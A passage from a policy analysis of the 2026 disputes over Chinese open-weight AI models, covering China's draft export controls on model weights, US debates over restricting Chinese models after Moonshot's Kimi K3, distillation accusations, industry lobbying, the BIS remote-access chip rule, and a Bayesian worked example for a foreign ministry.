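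A more concrete proposal followed on 16 October. China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 additions to the technologies whose export China controls, which ChinaTalk (2026) examined in detail. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights or its private technical secrets if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
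- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- it has reached a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including ability, use and training efficiency.

The first condition had little immediate effect, since the largest Chinese training runs reached about a fifth of its threshold. The Biden administration had used the same threshold in its diffusion rule. The second condition already covered Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models. The third could cover many more, because rankings differ and a model needs to do well in only one respect.

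The American rule had exempted all published weights, whereas the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. A company that wanted to publish a new model above the thresholds would therefore apparently have to ask permission first. Until the list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register with the commerce ministry. ChinaTalk suggested that a question on the registration form about exports without a contract might refer to open releases, but the ministry had not settled whether it does.

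ChinaTalk also pointed out that the exemption gave companies a reason to publish before the rule became final. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the ministries' month-long comment period. It might well have done so anyway, since it had published its earlier models.

If officials refuse a licence to a company that wants to publish its weights, outsiders will learn something about Beijing's priorities that they could not learn during the years when the two agreed. In a partial precedent, Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and a Chinese security review led to the reversal of the deal. Beijing was willing to override a company's wishes to stop the sale of technology to an American buyer. It is less clear whether Beijing would do the same to keep weights from everyone abroad, because it would lose the foreign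 influence that open models bring.

A ministry in Warsaw or Manila that chose Kimi to depend less on Washington would therefore have a stronger model than any open-weight American one. It could keep its copy, but it might need the approval of China's commerce ministry to get the next version.

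## The 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese models

In 2025 American companies and the White House wanted much the same thing from open models, so a foreign ministry could not tell whose aims the policy served. Their interests diverged in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 was good and cheap enough to alarm officials. Some of them wanted to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. Many American companies objected because they used those models or sold chips and cloud services to people who did.

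### How DeepSeek stayed off the Entity List

Officials could act against a Chinese developer by adding it to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations with which trade in controlled technology needs a licence. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. Such approval normally leads to a listing, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that the administration had held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing.

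That was a month before Kimi K3 appeared, so officials were already holding back to avoid a quarrel with China before American companies began their public campaign. Chinese experts called the delay "a positive signal" in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, but they were talking about relations between the two countries, not American policy on open models.

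Other proposals had failed in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese AI developers. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these. But by July 2026 some of those officials had left, and those more worried about national security had become more vocal.

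### Kimi K3 and the distillation accusation

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). That was expensive for a Chinese model, since DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87. American technology shares fell after the launch, and Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* compared the fall to the reaction to DeepSeek's R1.

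American companies already depended on earlier versions of Kimi. Fortune reported that the coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for lower-level work. Thinking Machines had used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, one of the strongest new American open models. A restriction on Chinese models could have hurt some of the American developers the White House wanted to encourage.

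On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* took this to imply a way around export controls. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions the day before. He later wrote that Entity List designations would also be "on the table".

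In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to covert copying on an industrial scale. This distinction let the White House keep supporting open weights while threatening a company that published them. His objection also did not apply to Thinking Machines, which had trained a model partly on Kimi's outputs but had no need to hide it.

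Moonshot denied the accusation and told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from architectural changes, according to VOA. Several researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible (GZERO Media, *Open vs. closed*, 2026), mainly because Moonshot had had little time to use Fable. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, noted that Fable and K3 had come out too close together for Fable to be an obvious main source of K3's abilities. The administration had also forced Fable off the market for part of June, which left Moonshot even less time to use it.

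There was better evidence that Moonshot had trained on the outputs of American models at some point. Hamit reported that Anthropic had previously accused Moonshot of querying Claude more than 3.4 million times through fake accounts. VOA reported that OpenAI had also linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning partly to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with Moonshot and are not neutral, but their claims are more specific than a general complaint about Chinese copying. Even if Moonshot did use American outputs, they may not account for most of K3's ability.

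In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The ministry was right about how common distillation was, but that did not rebut the charge of fraudulent access.

### The measures under discussion

"Ban" became the usual word for what Washington might do, but officials and members of Congress considered measures with very different effects.

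| Measure | Main effect | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation of a model developer | The developer needs a licence to obtain controlled American technology | No sign of one for Moonshot or DeepSeek |
| Financial sanctions for distillation | Foreign companies lose access to American business | Officials had threatened them but not used them |
| Ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers | American customers lose a convenient way to use the models | Officials had discussed it but not adopted it |
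| Public disclosure by American users | Companies risk embarrassment for using Chinese models | Officials were considering it |
| Ban on government purchases | Contractors have to remove Chinese models from products they sell to agencies | Bills were before Congress |

Even an Entity List designation might have done less than its supporters hoped. Axios reported that it would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had kept publishing open weights after being added to the list. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model, which anyone could still download, could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model that had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report gave the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) fresh reason to worry about Zhipu.

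A listing would not have affected a copy of Kimi already running in Warsaw, but it could have made later versions harder to build by further limiting Moonshot's access to American technology. For a foreign ministry, the dispute was mostly about supply in the American market, with indirect consequences for future Chinese models.

The immediate security case for restrictions was also weaker than the alarm about K3 suggested. Axios reported that a joint British and American evaluation found K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. The performance of Zhipu's model two months later made the longer-term worry more credible.

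### Who wanted what

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to defend open models. He shared a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. The signatories argued that open weights increased competition, gave customers more control and helped defenders against cyberattacks. They accepted that nobody could recall a model once it was published, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation and wanted officials to address its unlawful uses with targeted rules.

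OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories, but OpenAI joined within four days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 270 companies and organisations that had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. Absence from the first list is weak evidence of opposition, since Amazon signed late even though, as a cloud company, it had an obvious interest in hosting open models.

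The letter did not mention China, so a company could sign it and still want restrictions on Chinese developers, provided they did not affect open weights in general. That may explain why Reflection and Arcee signed on the first day. Both build American open models and might have gained customers if Kimi and Qwen had disappeared from the American market, but a rule against open weights as such would have hurt them badly. The French developer Mistral also signed, though the letter was about American leadership. A restriction on foreign open models could have set a precedent that hurt Mistral.

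| Company | Main interest | Effect of restricting Chinese models | Position in July and August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Selling chips | Fewer models for customers to run on its chips | Signed at once and led the campaign |
| Microsoft | Cloud services and software | Fewer models to host | Signed at once |
| Amazon | Cloud services | Fewer models to host | Signed later |
| Google | Cloud services and closed models, plus smaller open ones | Mixed | Signed later |
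| Meta | Advertising, with its own open models | Less competition, but a risk of wider rules | Signed at once |
| Reflection and Arcee | American open models | Less competition, but a risk of wider rules | Signed at once |
| Replit | Software built on other companies' models | Higher costs and less choice | Signed at once |
| OpenAI | Selling access to closed models | Fewer cheap rivals | Signed within four days |
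| Anthropic | Selling access to closed models | Fewer cheap rivals | Did not sign, but opposed a ban |

Nvidia and Replit behaved much as their business interests would predict. K3 was free to download, but it needed advanced Nvidia hardware to run well. Ji and Pedone (2026), in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, quoted a price of $4 million to $6 million per rack. Any organisation that ran K3 itself was therefore a potential customer for Nvidia or for a cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. Michele Catasta, president of the application builder Replit, welcomed the "price pressure" that Chinese models put on American ones, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

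Companies' public positions are harder to predict from whether they sell closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic both do, but neither publicly called for a ban. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" and that OpenAI believed in access. He told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue", and he said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

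Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thought barring American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but do little to stop attackers or the Chinese army. Amodei wanted tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control but doubted that wide access would always help defenders, because an attacker might be able to turn a virus into a weapon far faster than anyone could produce a defence.

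The New York Times reported that both companies had privately pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The report relied on current and former government and industry officials, and the newspaper was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. This does not necessarily contradict the companies' public statements. Brockman spoke only about his own conversations with officials, and Amodei openly wanted restrictions on chips and distillation. A company could sincerely oppose a ban on using Chinese models while supporting measures that would make future ones worse.

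OpenAI also had a reason to dislike government control over which models people could use, since a power to ban Moonshot's models might have helped it in July but caused it problems later. Forlini suggested that OpenAI and other companies feared further official intervention. OpenAI had needed to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in late June, a few weeks after officials forced Anthropic's two best models off the market.

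### Dean Ball's argument

The most controversial statement from OpenAI came from Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan before joining the company. Ball argued that if people can get good models free, investors will have less reason to fund better ones, and he therefore called open weights "inherently decelerationist". If private investment disappeared, he said, governments might provide AI themselves as public infrastructure. He called this outcome "full AI communism" and said it was what China proposed.

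Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objected that Ball had misunderstood how markets create value. Amazon and Nvidia also offered practical evidence against the first step of his argument, since they could pay for open models out of cloud and chip sales. But neither had published a model as capable as the best closed ones. If frontier models keep getting more expensive, Ball could still be right to worry about who will pay for them.

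Ball also predicted that the administration would settle on making it legally risky for companies to use Chinese models, which he called officials' "best strategy". David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that would benefit Ball's employer. Ball replied that he was making a prediction and did not think such poorly justified pressure was a good idea. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios.

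Sacks attributed the dispute to the leading closed developers, writing that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies proposed banning open models. The source did not name the companies, and Sacks had long opposed the closed developers on regulation, so neither statement shows what OpenAI or Anthropic asked for in July.

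These exchanges were a reason to doubt that OpenAI and the White House had coordinated in 2025. OpenAI's executives had political connections, and Brockman had given $26 million to a committee supporting President Trump, but a senior official and a presidential adviser still publicly attacked one of the company's policy leaders over Chinese models.

### What Washington did by December

On the day the open letter appeared, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies. It did not list any over distillation. According to The Decoder, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had debated the options with Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. After the industry protested, officials turned to making American models more competitive. People in the industry did not expect tough measures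 before President Xi's visit to the United States, then planned for September.

In August the administration finished a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. The framework left Chinese models to separate negotiations over access and government purchasing.

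*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October there was still no listing and no comprehensive federal policy on distillation. Companies had started to defend themselves. Anthropic limited access to its models' reasoning, banned tens of thousands of accounts and said it had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the volume of reasoning that others could extract. Sacks suggested that technical defences might make government action less urgent.

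Congress meanwhile considered narrower bans. A House bill would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relied on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department and extend it to models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, for example by fine-tuning or distillation. That wording might cover Cursor's Composer 2. It could also cover Inkling, depending on how much the Kimi data had contributed. An American company might have to choose between saving money by building on a Chinese model and selling to the government.

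The administration's most forceful action was on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote-access rule on 15 November, effective four days later. Chinese developers had been able to rent American chips in other countries without importing them. The bureau had advised that providing computing power was not itself an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

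The new licence requirement covers data centres that provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. That limit equals the performance of about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so 750 of them could do the same work in just under four months. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips without a licence to train a model of that kind, but training a flagship like K3 on that many would probably take far too long.

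The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later starts using its American chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit. Some operators that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. A data-centre owner in Manila could need Washington's approval to keep a Chinese customer, even though the Philippine government can still download Kimi freely.

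Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba relied on overseas data centres more than some other Chinese developers did. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the company could take more than a year between major releases, up from about six months, if it lost all overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the gap with American models to widen at first, but thought the rule could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable by pushing them towards domestic chips.

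Officials were also still looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models in the United States. On 18 November Reuters reported that they were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim was to embarrass those companies without imposing restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service, said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China compared the spread of Chinese models to the spread of Huawei equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. The committees found that the United States lacked an open alternative with competitive price and performance, and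 their first recommendation was to build one.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List, along with the cloud company Megaspeed and five other entities in South-East Asia, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. The department cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not mention Qwen or distillation. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips (The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*).

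### Updating the worked example

The ministry in the earlier example assigned a probability of 0.67 to H1, that Washington has its own strategy of spreading open models and would keep to it against companies' wishes. The alternative, H2, is that Washington backs whatever its companies want. Leaving aside the Energy Department's projects, the ministry can now ask how likely "no ban" was under each hypothesis.

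Under H1, a government determined to spread American open models might push Chinese ones out of its own market even if Nvidia and Microsoft objected, so the ministry puts the probability of no ban at 0.4. It puts that probability at 0.85 under H2 because most companies that spoke publicly opposed restrictions. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.85, or 0.47, which lowers the odds of H1 from 2:1 to 0.94:1 and its probability from 0.67 to about 0.48.

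This apparently substantial change depends on assuming that the companies all wanted the same thing. The ministry might instead think that a government under H2 would follow OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading sellers of AI models. If it also believes the reports of their private lobbying, it could put the probability of no ban under H2 at only 0.3. The absence of a ban would then raise the probability of H1 to 0.73, because officials would have refused a request from the companies that mattered most.

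Relations with Beijing also weaken the evidence. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that the wish to avoid friction would have prevented a ban whatever else officials wanted. The original probabilities would then apply only to the other 30 per cent of cases:

probability of no ban under H1 = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82

probability of no ban under H2 = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.955

The ratio rises to 0.86, and the probability of H1 falls only slightly, to 0.63. The 70 per cent figure is illustrative, but the delay over DeepSeek in June is good evidence that the concern was real. It is less clear how strong the concern remained. The remote-access rule probably harmed Moonshot more than a listing would have, and officials issued it anyway. They may have thought that a rule about data centres would offend Beijing less than naming China's best-known AI companies.

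The ministry might also question the estimate of 0.4. Removing Kimi from American cloud services would not make anyone in Manila use Ergo, and it could hurt American start-ups that build on Chinese weights. A government with a sincere strategy for open models could therefore have opposed a ban as firmly as Nvidia did.

| What the ministry assumes | No ban under H1 | No ban under H2 | Probability of H1 afterwards |
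|---|---|---|---|
| Officials under H2 follow the companies that opposed restrictions | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Officials under H2 follow OpenAI and Anthropic, which privately wanted restrictions | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Fear of friction with Beijing would probably have prevented a ban anyway | 0.82 | 0.955 | 0.63 |
| A government with an open-model strategy would also oppose a ban | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

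The dispute was a real conflict of interests among American companies and among officials, rather than between the state and companies. The Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule in its own name, but stressed in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale saw this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule. A week later on television, Bessent blamed Lutnick's department for the delay in listing Megaspeed, though President Trump later backed Lutnick, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

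The rule itself may seem a better test, because officials went ahead with it against the wishes of Nvidia, one of the country's most powerful companies. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business" (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). In 2025 the White House had backed Nvidia's successful campaign against a chip-control bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defence act.

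But Nvidia was unusually weak when the rule appeared. Huang had resigned days earlier in a scandal linked to Megaspeed, and the board did not reinstate him until after the rule took effect. Amodei had also asked for action against this kind of workaround, so a defender of H2 could say that officials had listened to a different company. The rule also concerned chips, so it is little help in judging Washington's commitment to open models, as with the earlier chip controls.
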